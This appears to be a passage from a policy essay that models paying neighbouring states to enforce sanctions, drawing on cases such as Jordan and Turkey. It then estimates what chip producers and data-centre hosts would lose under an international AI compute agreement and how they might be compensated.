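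Once it has joined, it can enforce the sanctions and receive T + S, or take the money and let the trade through. If it cheats, it earns G from the trade. With probability p the donors detect the breach, stop the payment and impose other penalties worth F. Otherwise the neighbour keeps T as well. On average, cheating is worth G + (1 − p)T − pF, so enforcing is the better choice if

S + p(T + F) ≥ G.

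If G is $600 million a year, S is $100 million and F is $200 million, a state needs a payment of $500 million a year to join. The payment it needs to comply depends on the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection (p) | Payment needed to join | Payment needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 467 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 1,800 |

If detection is certain, donors need to pay the neighbour less to stop it cheating than to persuade it to join, because the penalties apply only to a state that has joined and cheated. If a state that refused to join faced the same penalties, a payment of 300 would be enough to achieve both. Once the probability of detection, p, falls below about 0.71, a payment just large enough to persuade the neighbour to join is too small to stop it cheating. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 then cuts the necessary payment from 800 to 633, so it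 would be worth spending up to 167 a year on inspectors to achieve that increase.

The American and British governments knew about Jordan's oil purchases, yet American presidents waived the penalty every year. In practice p is the chance that donors both notice a breach and respond, and for Jordan it was close to zero. Drezner argues that a coalition has an incentive to threaten to punish defectors, but that its incentives change once they defect. Even a credible threat to cut aid might have failed, because Jordan's oil subsidy was worth more than its American aid.

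A grant that the neighbour keeps whether or not it enforces has no effect on the second condition. Enforcing is worth T + S, and cheating is worth G + T − pF. T cancels, which leaves S + pF ≥ G. With p at 0.5, the left side is 200 and the right side is 600, and a grant of 5,000 would not change either number. Such a grant can still help a willing government that has too few customs officers. It may also work if the government thinks its conduct will affect whether it gets another grant next year.

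Cutting the neighbour off for longer reduces the necessary payment, but only down to a point. If a neighbour that was caught also lost the next two years of payments, it would return to open trade in those years and earn G, so each year it would lose only the amount by which T + S exceeds G. With this longer cutoff, the necessary payment at p = 0.5 falls from 800 to 600. A neighbour that receives exactly 500 would lose nothing in the later years, because it is no better off inside the sanctions than outside.

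Donors can also reduce G. If a new road makes the target's route much less valuable and G falls from 600 to 200, the neighbour will comply at p = 0.5 without any yearly payment. This is the best argument for replacement transport, but the gain lasts only as long as the new route works, as Zambia found in 1978. A new route also does little for a state like Mozambique, which earned its money by carrying the target's goods.

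The target can raise G in the same way. Iraq was in effect paying Jordan for weak enforcement with cheap oil, which it could cut off at any time, and it could see at once whether Jordan was keeping its side of the bargain.

### Why the price is hard to set

Donors do not know G. If a neighbour whose G is 600 convinces them that it is 1,200, the payment needed at p = 0.5 rises from 800 to 2,000. Donors who expect exaggeration will discount every claim, and an honest neighbour will then receive too little. S is even harder to check than G, because it depends on how a government sees its own security. A government bargaining for money has a reason to sound reluctant even when it would enforce the sanctions without payment.

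Compensation also creates moral hazard, where people protected against a loss take less care to avoid it. A neighbour that receives money for every lost export has less reason to look for new customers. Boutros-Ghali's short counting period limits this problem, but the EU's open-ended oil exemption does not.

The bargain also changes the longer sanctions last. If the crisis fades from memory and S falls from 100 to zero, while the target improves its offer and G rises to 700, the payment needed at p = 0.5 goes from 800 to 1,200. The neighbour will ask to renegotiate, and donors who have relied on it for years to enforce sanctions at its border will find it hard to refuse. Drezner adds that pressure from exporters grows with time, since they can argue that the sanctions have not changed the target's behaviour. But if firms find other markets, G falls and the donors want new terms. A long contract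 protects each side from the other's demands to renegotiate, but it can leave donors paying for losses that have disappeared.

Slow disbursement makes a promise worth less than its face value. Turkey had received 45 per cent of its promised aid by May 1991. The same share of the 800 in the example is 360, which is too little even to make joining worthwhile. Donors can still withhold the unpaid money after a breach. This works only if the neighbour believes that good conduct will bring the next instalment, and the delays to Turkey's aid do not seem to have been tied to its conduct.

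The analysis so far treats G and T as going to the same government. In practice the treasury receives the aid, while drivers and traders earn the profits from smuggling. A smuggler compares the profit on a load with the risk of losing it, and a grant to the finance ministry changes neither. Drezner cites a press report that more than 1,000 lorries a week were passing between Macedonia and Serbia during the sanctions on Yugoslavia. A government might want to enforce the sanctions and still fail to stop the smuggling. To change the smugglers' calculation, it would have to catch more of them or pass some of the aid on to people who had lost their work.

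Smuggling can also change what the government wants, as Turkey's tax on Iraqi fuel suggests. The Dish's *The Problem With Sanctions* (2009) quotes Drezner's summary of Peter Andreas's research on Yugoslavia, which found that evasion could bring together politicians, organised crime and smuggling networks in neighbouring states, and that the networks could outlast the sanctions. Officials who profit from that trade still have a reason to keep the border open even if the state is compensated.

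Payments to one state can attract claims from others. *Buying Allies*, an article on payments in military coalitions, identifies three kinds of likely recipient: states that lack the means to deploy, states that the leading powers think critical, and opportunists who see a chance for a bargain. Sanctions coalitions probably face the same mixture. If donors pay one essential neighbour 800 and ten other states then claim 100 each, meeting every claim raises the bill to 1,800 without improving enforcement. Donors would find it hard to refuse the ten if they have really lost money.

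### What the studies measured

Most statistical research on sanctions examines why states cooperate, or whether cooperation makes the target give way, and does not record who received payments. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, used game theory, statistics and case studies to explain how governments win partners. She found that they often use persuasion, threats and promises, and that credible commitments help. Drezner takes her work as evidence that multilateral support is expensive. This suggests that side payments are a normal part of sanctions, but the evidence mainly concerns why states join rather than whether they keep enforcing.

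Drezner used cases from 1914 to 1990 collected by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Earlier tests on the same data had found that cooperation either made no difference or was associated with failure. He scored the target's concessions from 0 to 4 and cooperation among the sanctioning states from 1 to 4, and tested whether the backing of an international organisation changed the relationship between cooperation and concessions. Of his 110 cases, 61 had no cooperation and only 10 had significant cooperation.

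Without an organisation's support, more cooperation went with smaller concessions (a coefficient of −0.594, significant at the 1 per cent level). An organisation's support added 0.915 to that coefficient, bringing it to about +0.32. The 0.915 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so cooperation did work differently with an organisation behind it. But this does not establish that the +0.32 differs from zero, which it would have to for organised cooperation to beat acting alone. When Drezner measured success by how far the target met the stated demand, the added effect narrowly missed significance.

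Drezner also tested whether smuggling was to blame. If it was, extra partners should have raised the target's costs only when an organisation was monitoring them. But the average cost rose from about 1 per cent of the target's national product with no cooperation to 3.6 per cent with significant cooperation, and was nearly as high without an organisation as with one. He concludes that governments changing their minds did more damage than smugglers. That may be true on average across the 110 cases, but the average is weak evidence about a target whose remaining trade crosses one or two land borders.

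Drezner suggests that organisations help by channelling side payments, reassuring members that the others are holding firm, and helping governments resist domestic pressure. He cites the payments to Jordan and Turkey as examples of side payments. His data do not separate these effects, so the result would look the same if the payments had done nothing.

*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), by the political scientist Bryan Early, covers nearly 100 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Early counted a third state as a trade-based sanctions buster if its trade with the target rose dramatically after the sanctions began. Support from one such state made the sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year. Stopping it could therefore be worth a large payment, although Early writes that winning its cooperation tends to be difficult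 and costly. Most of his sanctions busters were not frontline states. Cuba, for example, relied on trade with Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France, although Iran used its close neighbour, the United Arab Emirates.

Early's earlier study, *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, covers 77 cases from 1950 to 1990 and finds that a sanctioning state's close allies were more likely than others to bust its sanctions. One explanation is that F is small for an ally. Early argues that third parties "use their alliance relationships as cover" when the trade is profitable (quoted in the lecture notes *Sanctions Enforcement*). The American waivers for Turkey fit this well. If he is right, donors who pay an ally are paying the kind of state they are least willing to punish.

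Early and Robert Spice also compared five international organisations across 164 sanctions episodes. According to Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic* (2014), sanctions by the European Union and the Arab League kept their members from sanctions-busting, while those of the UN and two other large organisations did not. Early and Spice attribute this partly to large bodies finding it harder to monitor members and to keep them in line with side payments. However, they measured membership, sanctions obligations and trade, not payments. The EU also differs from the UN in much more than size, since it has its own courts, a common market and a budget that redistributes money between members.

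This seems to contradict Drezner, who found that international organisations helped, but the two studies measure different outcomes. UN backing might persuade a target to make concessions even as some members traded more with it. Drezner also did not examine each organisation separately.

*Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) estimates how large payments would have to be to share the burden of sanctions fairly. It uses a simulation of world trade to calculate the transfers that would leave every coalition member with the same percentage loss of welfare, which is roughly its real income.

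| | Iran, 2012 | Russia, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Total transfers | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Standard error | $117 million | $1.8 billion |
| Largest payer | United States, $1.7 billion | United States, $2.7 billion |
| Largest recipients, by share of national output | Greece 0.15%, South Korea 0.09%, Turkey 0.02% | Lithuania 0.65%, Estonia 0.38%, Latvia 0.31% |

These are modest sums for a coalition of more than 30 states, but the standard errors understate their uncertainty. An earlier version of the work, described on the website of CEPR, a network of economists, put the Iran fund at $591 million. A change in the modelling therefore raised the estimate about fivefold, far more than its stated margin of error.

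Chowdhry and colleagues say that burden sharing could stabilise coalitions and attract new members, but they do not test this. Their transfers depend on a country's losses, not its conduct, so in the simple model they give countries a reason to join but not to comply. They find that Estonia and Latvia bear high costs while imposing little on Russia. But their simulation assumes that goods travel directly from seller to buyer, so it leaves out the value of a border that stops goods from being sent on.

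The effect of payments would be hard to estimate even with a complete list of them. *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions* argues that governments may seek an organisation's backing when they expect other states to bust the sanctions. Donors probably also consider expected sanctions-busting when they choose whom to pay. If they pay the neighbours most likely to cheat, those neighbours may cheat more than unpaid ones even if the payments reduce their cheating.

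### Whether bought cooperation weakens a coalition

Drezner's results suggest that acting alone can be better than assembling reluctant partners. Such partners may give only weak support, and a target that knows this has a reason to wait for the coalition to break up. After Argentina left the grain embargo, Australia and Canada also sold more grain to the Soviet Union, which imported a record 31 million tonnes in 1980. The United States then dropped the embargo. According to Cato Unbound's summary, Hufbauer also thought coalitions were "not terribly helpful".

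The grain case is weak evidence against payment, because it was the Soviet Union that paid Argentina to leave. Drezner thinks only inducements can reduce some states' incentive to defect, since threats to punish them aren't credible. He objects to fragile cooperation, which a side payment may strengthen.

His finding may also depend on the data. The political science site PoliSciData summarises a study that used TIES, another collection of sanctions cases, and found that multilateral sanctions were more likely than unilateral ones to change the target's policy. This advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved, so institutions matter in both sets of results.

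A government that acts alone can stop its own trade with the target, but it cannot close another country's trade routes. The United States could not have shut Turkey's pipeline except by force. If the target's remaining trade depends on one neighbour, sanctioning governments must either persuade that neighbour or accept that the trade will continue.

The objection is more convincing when a state cooperates in return for weaker sanctions, as with Hungary's pipeline oil and Jordan's purchases from Iraq. Cash from donors would not have given Jordan a stake in keeping the loophole open, although it would have given it a reason to want the sanctions to continue.

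### The cases against the model

The table compares the main cases on the features relevant to the second condition. "None known" means the case record shows no rule linking relief to how well the neighbour enforced.

| Case | Paid | Conditional on conduct | Monitored | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 1973–78 | About 22% of its costs by 1975, besides a Chinese railway loan | None known | UN missions assessed needs, not the border | Until October 1978 |
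| Mozambique, 1976–79 | Far less than it expected to lose | None known | UN missions assessed needs, not the border | Until the sanctions ended |
| Danube states, 1992–95 | Mostly loans, plus foreign customs staff | None known | Yes, at the border | Mostly for large cargoes; much fuel got through |
| Jordan, 1990–2003 | Cheap Iraqi oil and American aid | On paper, but Washington waived the penalty | Incomplete reports; no outside checks on the road to Iraq | Not for oil |
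| Turkey, 1990–2003 | $1.9 billion by May 1991 | On paper, but Washington waived the penalty | Washington knew of the fuel trade | Yes for the pipeline; no for fuel in lorries |
| Hungary and Slovakia, since 2022 | Exemption for pipeline oil | No target in the EU rule; American waivers expire | Trade is open and legal | Not a test, since the oil is exempt |
| Iraq, 2018–25 | Waivers for Iranian energy | Partly, through short renewals | Restricted payment accounts | Gas imports continued after the electricity waiver lapsed |
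| Finland, the Baltic states and Poland, since 2022 | Little for lost trade | None known | Their own border services, with EU equipment | Trade almost completely cut off |

Mozambique and the EU's eastern members enforced most thoroughly and received little compensation. This fits the model if S was high. Mozambique's government wanted the Rhodesian regime to fall, and the eastern members feel threatened by Russia. For such states, compensation is mainly a matter of fairness, though a willing government may still run out of money.

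Turkey's pipeline is the best example of paid enforcement. The aid was substantial, and nobody can run a large pipeline in secret, so the probability of detection, p, was close to 1. But Turkey closed the pipeline before donors had promised anything, and the waivers came later, when the dispute was over fuel carried by lorry. The payment may have helped keep the pipeline closed, or Turkey may have kept it closed anyway for the sake of its alliance with the United States.

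None of the eight cases combines a substantial payment, a condition on conduct, independent monitoring and donors who stopped paying after a breach. The Danube states had monitors but no conditional money, and Jordan faced a condition that Washington did not apply. The cases therefore cannot show whether a well-designed payment would keep neighbours enforcing sanctions. They offer better evidence that a penalty becomes less effective when the government that can impose it keeps waiving it.

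The table's eight cases are also too few for a reliable comparison. Four features that are either present or absent can combine in sixteen ways, and G and S differ in every case as well. Successful smuggling leaves few records, so the last column probably overstates how well some neighbours enforced the sanctions. The selection is also uneven, because neighbours that lost little, asked for nothing and enforced quietly have left historians much less to study.

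The nearest thing to an experiment came in September 1990, when Saudi Arabia supplied Jordan with oil for three weeks. Jordan evidently used the Saudi oil while it was available, but that was too short a time to show whether it would have given up Iraqi oil permanently, particularly once Iraq began offering half of it free.

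## What chip producers and data-centre hosts would give up under an AI agreement

Sanctions take away trade that the target country's neighbours already have. An international agreement limiting advanced AI could restrict chips, the training of advanced systems, or compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. It would also take away some existing trade, but much of the loss would be in sales and data centres that firms have only planned.

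Under an AI agreement, governments could cap the number of advanced chips that factories make, or ban exports of them to some countries. They could also restrict clusters, which are large groups of chips linked to work as one machine, or training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), cites plans that would limit the share of compute AI companies use for research, often to less than 20 per cent.

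### No agreement yet limits compute

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limited chips, compute or training runs. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The United States and China have not gone beyond talks. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of these. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought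 the two governments might agree to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules.

Other negotiations are voluntary or about something else. Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, without committing to binding limits. Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four proposed safeguards as human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit, none of which is a limit on compute. As of November, 11 governments had backed a voluntary pledge on AI's environmental impact, which covers data centres. South Korea had signed, but the United States and China had not.

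In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he conceded the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify, and that Trump rejected a slowdown the same weekend. Any estimate of what states would lose therefore has to assume the agreement's terms as well as its effects.

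### Who is exposed

A few firms dominate each stage of the short supply chain for advanced chips. The table gives one measure of the business at each stage. The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the states.

| Stage | State | Size of the business |
|---|---|---|
| Making processors | Taiwan | TSMC's revenue: $46.7 billion, July to September 2026 |
| Making memory chips | South Korea | Chip exports: $63.0 billion, November 2026 |
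| Chip-making machines | Netherlands | ASML's sales: €32.7 billion, 2025 |
| Chip-making machines | Japan | Tokyo Electron's sales: ¥2.43 trillion (about $16 billion), year to March 2025 |
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia's revenue: $215.9 billion, year to January 2026 |
| Hosting data centres | Malaysia | Power supply agreements for about 6 gigawatts, 2025 |
| Hosting data centres | United Arab Emirates | A planned campus of 5 gigawatts, announced in May 2025 |

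The United States is also the largest host, with about three-quarters of the computing power that the research group Epoch AI could trace in a 2025 survey of AI clusters. The Malaysian and Emirati figures are for contracts and plans, and developers may never build all of that capacity.

South Korea's trade depends on chips more than ever before. Semiconductors made up 51.8 per cent of its exports in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, up from 28.3 per cent, or $17.26 billion, a year earlier (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea's export figures hit record high for six consecutive months*, 2025). An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026) thought a serious fall unlikely without a sharp slowdown in AI investment and data-centre construction, or a worse technology dispute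 between the United States and China. An AI agreement might deliberately cause such a slowdown in investment and construction.

South Korea's claim would depend heavily on the baseline. If an agreement cut its chip exports to $15 billion a month, the monthly loss would be $48 billion measured against November 2026, but little more than $2 billion measured against November 2025. Part of the increase between those dates came from higher memory prices, which might have fallen even without an agreement. Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) points out that the official figures do not show how much of the growth came from prices, or how much was high-bandwidth memory, the type that feeds data to AI processors.

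South Korea also wants to host data centres. Infobae's *Exportaciones surcoreanas logran 121.640 millones de dólares en noviembre debido a chips* (2026) puts the country's planned investment in chips, data centres and robotics-style "physical AI" at $947 billion or more. Work began in late November on a data-centre complex that could cost $90 billion.

### Firm revenue and state income

A chip maker's revenue is much larger than what its government or home economy would lose without it. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, earned 68 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from high-performance computing, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Because that category includes more than AI chips, its $31.8 billion is the most revenue that an agreement aimed at AI chips could have affected in that quarter.

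TSMC's operating profit was 58.7 per cent of revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), or about $27.4 billion. At Taiwan's standard corporate tax rate of 20 per cent, the government would receive about $5.5 billion of this. It also owns about 6 per cent of TSMC through a development fund, and its share of the net profit was about $1.5 billion. Together, these come to about $7 billion for the quarter, or 15 per cent of TSMC's revenue. This estimate ignores research credits, which reduce the tax, and taxes on dividends, which add to the state's income.

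Fifteen per cent of revenue is still a large sum for Taiwan. Over a year the corporate tax alone would come to about $22 billion (NT$700 billion), nearly a quarter of the central government's budget. Taiwan would also lose wages and orders for local suppliers. But foreign investors own roughly 70 per cent of TSMC, so most of a payment that replaced the firm's lost profit would go to people outside Taiwan.

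The same caution applies to South Korea. Its imports rose by 42.4 per cent in the year to November, partly because chip makers were buying foreign machines, so some of the export income leaves the country. The Bank of Korea raised its growth forecast for 2027 to 4.1 per cent but said it was uncertain how much the chip industry's gains would lift domestic demand.

### A one-gigawatt data centre

A host's share is smaller still. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre in Malaysia has foreign owners and rents its chips to an AI company. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a site of this size costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion. This example uses a cost of $55 billion.

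One estimate of the rent comes from a contract that OpenAI reportedly signed with Oracle in 2025, worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt site running at 80 per cent of capacity uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 US cents each, close to Malaysia's average base tariff, that electricity costs about $700 million.

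| Where the $13.3 billion goes each year | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment, replaced after 5 years | $7.0bn | Nvidia and its suppliers abroad |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment, over 15 years | $1.3bn | Foreign equipment makers and local builders |
| Interest and upkeep (assumed) | $1.8bn | Mostly foreign lenders and contractors |
| Electricity | $0.7bn | The Malaysian power company |
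| Wages for 500 staff at $30,000 (assumed) | $0.015bn | Mostly local workers |
| Profit before tax | about $2.5bn | Foreign owners, less Malaysian tax |

Malaysia's standard corporate tax rate of 24 per cent would raise $600 million, but the actual revenue could be almost nothing, because Malaysia and many other hosts offer investment allowances to attract data centres, and a foreign owner may book much of the profit elsewhere. If half the electricity bill pays for fuel and imported equipment, Malaysia keeps the other $350 million.

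Land adds little to what hosts would give up. Microsoft paid about $95 million for 123 acres in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2024. At that price, a 500-acre site would sell for $386 million, or about $19 million a year at 5 per cent interest.

Malaysia would therefore keep between $0.4 billion and $1 billion a year, or 3 to 7 per cent of the rent. It would also receive one-off income from construction. If local firms did a quarter of the $20 billion of work not paid to Nvidia, they would receive $5 billion, though they would spend some of it on imported materials. Malaysia would lose this construction income if an agreement stopped the project before building began, but not if it closed a finished site.

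These figures do not account for other uses of the country's resources. If Malaysia was short of electricity, the power company could sell the data centre's power to factories and lose little. If the company had built a power station for the data centre, other customers might have to pay for a station that was no longer needed.

In the Gulf the state is often an owner as well as a host. Abu Dhabi's ruling family and state investors back G42, the company building the Emirati campus. If the host state owned the Malaysian site in the example, it would receive the whole $2.5 billion of profit, and its annual stake would be about $2.9 billion instead of $0.4 billion to $1 billion. It would also bear the fall in the value of $35 billion of chips if an agreement forbade their use. Two states that host identical data centres could therefore lose very different amounts.

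### What export controls have cost so far

The closest evidence comes from controls on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own in 2023 under American pressure.

| Firm | Loss it announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, United States | Up to $2.5 billion of sales in its 2023 financial year | Total sales rose from $25.8 billion to $26.5 billion |
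| ASML, Netherlands | In 2024, an amount equal to 10 to 15 per cent of its 2023 sales to China | China's share of machine sales rose from 29 to 41 per cent |
| Nvidia, United States | A $4.5 billion charge and $2.5 billion of sales it could not ship, in the quarter to April 2025 | Total sales rose 65 per cent over the financial year |

ASML's expected loss was roughly €0.6 billion to €1 billion. Its Chinese customers more than made up for this by buying older machines that the controls still allowed, and some were probably stocking up in case the rules became stricter. Tokyo Electron had a similar experience, and almost half of its sales came from China in the spring of 2024. Some of these purchases would otherwise have come later, and China's share of ASML's machine sales fell to about a third in 2025.

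Nvidia's loss was more direct. It had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier American rules, and when Washington required licences for that chip too, Nvidia could not easily sell it elsewhere. The ban cost Nvidia less on its better chips, because other customers wanted more of them than it could supply. A firm may have lost sales to the controls even if its total sales grew, since it might have grown faster without them.

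The United States barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China from the end of 2024, which hurt Samsung more than any other South Korean firm. South Korea's total exports to China nevertheless reached a record $30.6 billion in November 2026, up 154 per cent from a year earlier. The worldwide memory shortage affected exports far more than this one control did.

Lost customers may not come back when a ban ends. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, a more powerful chip that the United States now licenses for China, because they were building their own supply. Bessent supports tight controls and had a reason to play down their cost. But if he is right, the 1993 method's short counting period would miss part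 of Nvidia's loss.

No government is publicly known to have received payment for adopting these controls. In 2024 the Netherlands announced €2.5 billion of its own money for housing, transport and training around ASML's headquarters, to persuade the company not to expand abroad. The United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion and Samsung more than $4 billion to build factories in America. This money went to the firms rather than their governments, though the programme restricted recipients from expanding advanced production in China. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, he wanted the American government to take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

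South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix received an exemption that let them keep importing the American machines their factories in China need without separate licences. In 2025 Washington withdrew this permission and then granted approval for 2026 only, so the firms now face the same uncertainty as a refinery that depends on short waivers.

### The new American rule for hosts

American controls began to affect hosts more directly on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.

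The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With their servers and cooling, these would draw about one megawatt, a thousandth of the example data centre's capacity. A large host could therefore need a licence for even a small Chinese customer.

Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives American operators an advantage over local ones, which may reduce the host country's share of the profit even if the number of data centres stays the same. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington can restrict imports from it. The rule includes no payment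 to hosts.

Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump Threatens "Tremendous Tax" On US Companies Building AI Data Centres Overseas* notes that he gave few details and had not discussed the idea with his administration beforehand. If he imposed the tax, Malaysia could lose projects even without an AI agreement, and an assessor would have to leave those projects out of Malaysia's claim.

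### How losses depend on the restriction

A ban on sales to some buyers costs chip makers little while other buyers are short of chips, as the controls on China have shown. AI companies elsewhere bought the chips that Chinese firms could not. A worldwide limit would restrict those companies too, so the China controls are much weaker evidence of what it would cost chip makers.

A cap on training might cost chip makers very little or a great deal. If an AI company may use only 20 per cent of its compute for research, it can use the rest to run finished models for paying customers, and it might keep buying chips if those customers wanted more computing power. But companies buy many chips because they expect to train larger models. Zavier Wong, a market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), said chip makers "would feel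 it quickly" if the biggest buyers spent less, whether because of funding costs or because AI companies slowed the development of new models.

A cap on training would affect hosts less evenly. A data centre near its users can run finished models for them, while a site built far from any city for cheap power may have been designed mainly for training.

A cap on the world's total compute would hurt chip makers much sooner than hosts. Suppose chip sales have doubled every year and each chip lasts five years. If sales were 100 in the last year before the cap, they were 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 in the four years before that. Once total compute can no longer grow, firms buy new chips only to replace old ones.

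| Year under the cap | Chips that wear out and need replacing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 |

Chip sales fall by 94 per cent in the first year, but data centres stay open and their hosts earn as much as before. By the fifth year sales have recovered. Real sales would fall less sharply if owners replaced chips early to save electricity, though they would need fewer new chips because each would do more work. Orders for chip-making machines would take longer to recover, because factories that can already make enough chips to replace worn-out ones don't need to expand. The Netherlands and Japan, which make these machines, could therefore lose heavily even if the cap didn't mention them.

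A complete halt to the production of advanced AI chips would cost the producers most. TSMC would lose up to $31.8 billion a quarter, depending on whether it could use its factories for other chips. It also spent $40.6 billion on equipment and other long-term assets in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those assets would lose their value. Owners of existing data centres might gain, since their chips would become scarce and they could charge more for them.

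A partial limit on production could help chip makers. If an agreement cut output by 20 per cent and the price rose by 30 per cent, revenue would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04) and costs would fall. Buyers, including countries that neither make chips nor host large data centres, would bear the loss. The chip makers' gain could disappear if the agreement also capped training, because buyers might want fewer chips.

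## How an AI agreement could compensate them, and whether it must

Taiwan and South Korea could lose far more under a worldwide limit on chips than Jordan or Turkey lost from the sanctions on Iraq, but that doesn't mean anyone would have to compensate them. They would be joining an agreement voluntarily, and they have more bargaining power than Jordan had.

### How far the comparison with sanctions holds

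The Security Council's August 1990 ban on trade with Iraq bound Jordan at once, and Jordan asked for relief afterwards. An AI agreement would bind only the states that accepted it, unless the Council imposed it under Chapter VII. A chip-producing state could therefore set its terms before it gave anything up, so payment would be more an incentive to join than relief.

| | Neighbour under UN sanctions | Chip producer under an AI agreement |
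|---|---|---|
| What binds it | The Security Council's decision | Its own consent |
| What it gives up | Trade with one target | Part of its own industry, whoever the customers are |
| When it bargains | Mostly after the ban | Before joining |
| What its refusal does | Opens one route for smuggling | May defeat the limit, since there are few other suppliers |

A producer's position is weaker than the table suggests. The fullest draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little less than some leading models needed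 in 2025, and inspect every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Under the first article of Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, only members could own AI chips or the factories that make them. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to anyone else. A state that stayed out to protect its chip industry could therefore lose it. Scher and colleagues call the ability to keep making chips a "positive incentive to join", but it is an incentive only because members threaten to take that ability away from states that stay out, through sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

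If members carried out that threat against Taiwan by cutting off TSMC, they would lose most of their own supply of the most advanced logic chips, because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of them. TSMC in turn depends on Dutch machines and American design software. Both sides therefore have reason to settle, and the settlement could include money.

A producer would lose much of this bargaining power after joining. Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, so a producer could not leave with its industry intact if the other members stopped paying. Turkey waited nine months for less than half of its promised aid, so a producer would be sensible to ask for payment in advance. The other members would want to withhold payment until inspectors had confirmed compliance. As a compromise, a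 neutral bank could hold the money and release an instalment after each inspection.

Countries that host data centres resemble frontline states more closely. Many countries have the land and electricity to be hosts, so no single one can defeat an agreement by refusing to join, but each one outside it offers a place for unmonitored chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, most large data centres could stay where they are, but members would have to move smaller clusters into fewer, monitored buildings, so a country with many small sites would lose some of them.

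Taiwan raises a problem that no frontline state had. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors already visit its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States. That would settle inspection, but compensation would remain a problem. In the draft, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China adopts the budget by consensus, so China could block any payment to Taiwan. The United States would probably have to pay Taiwan separately.

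### What the published proposals offer

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but none of its fifteen articles pays a state for lost production. Compensation appears in an appendix about finding existing chips: "Governments may offer compensation for individuals or organizations to proactively consolidate their chips." This money would go to chip owners, whom the American government might have to pay anyway, because the Constitution requires it to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. To win over reluctant states, Scher and colleagues mention security, access to AI infrastructure and, if those fail, economic sanctions.

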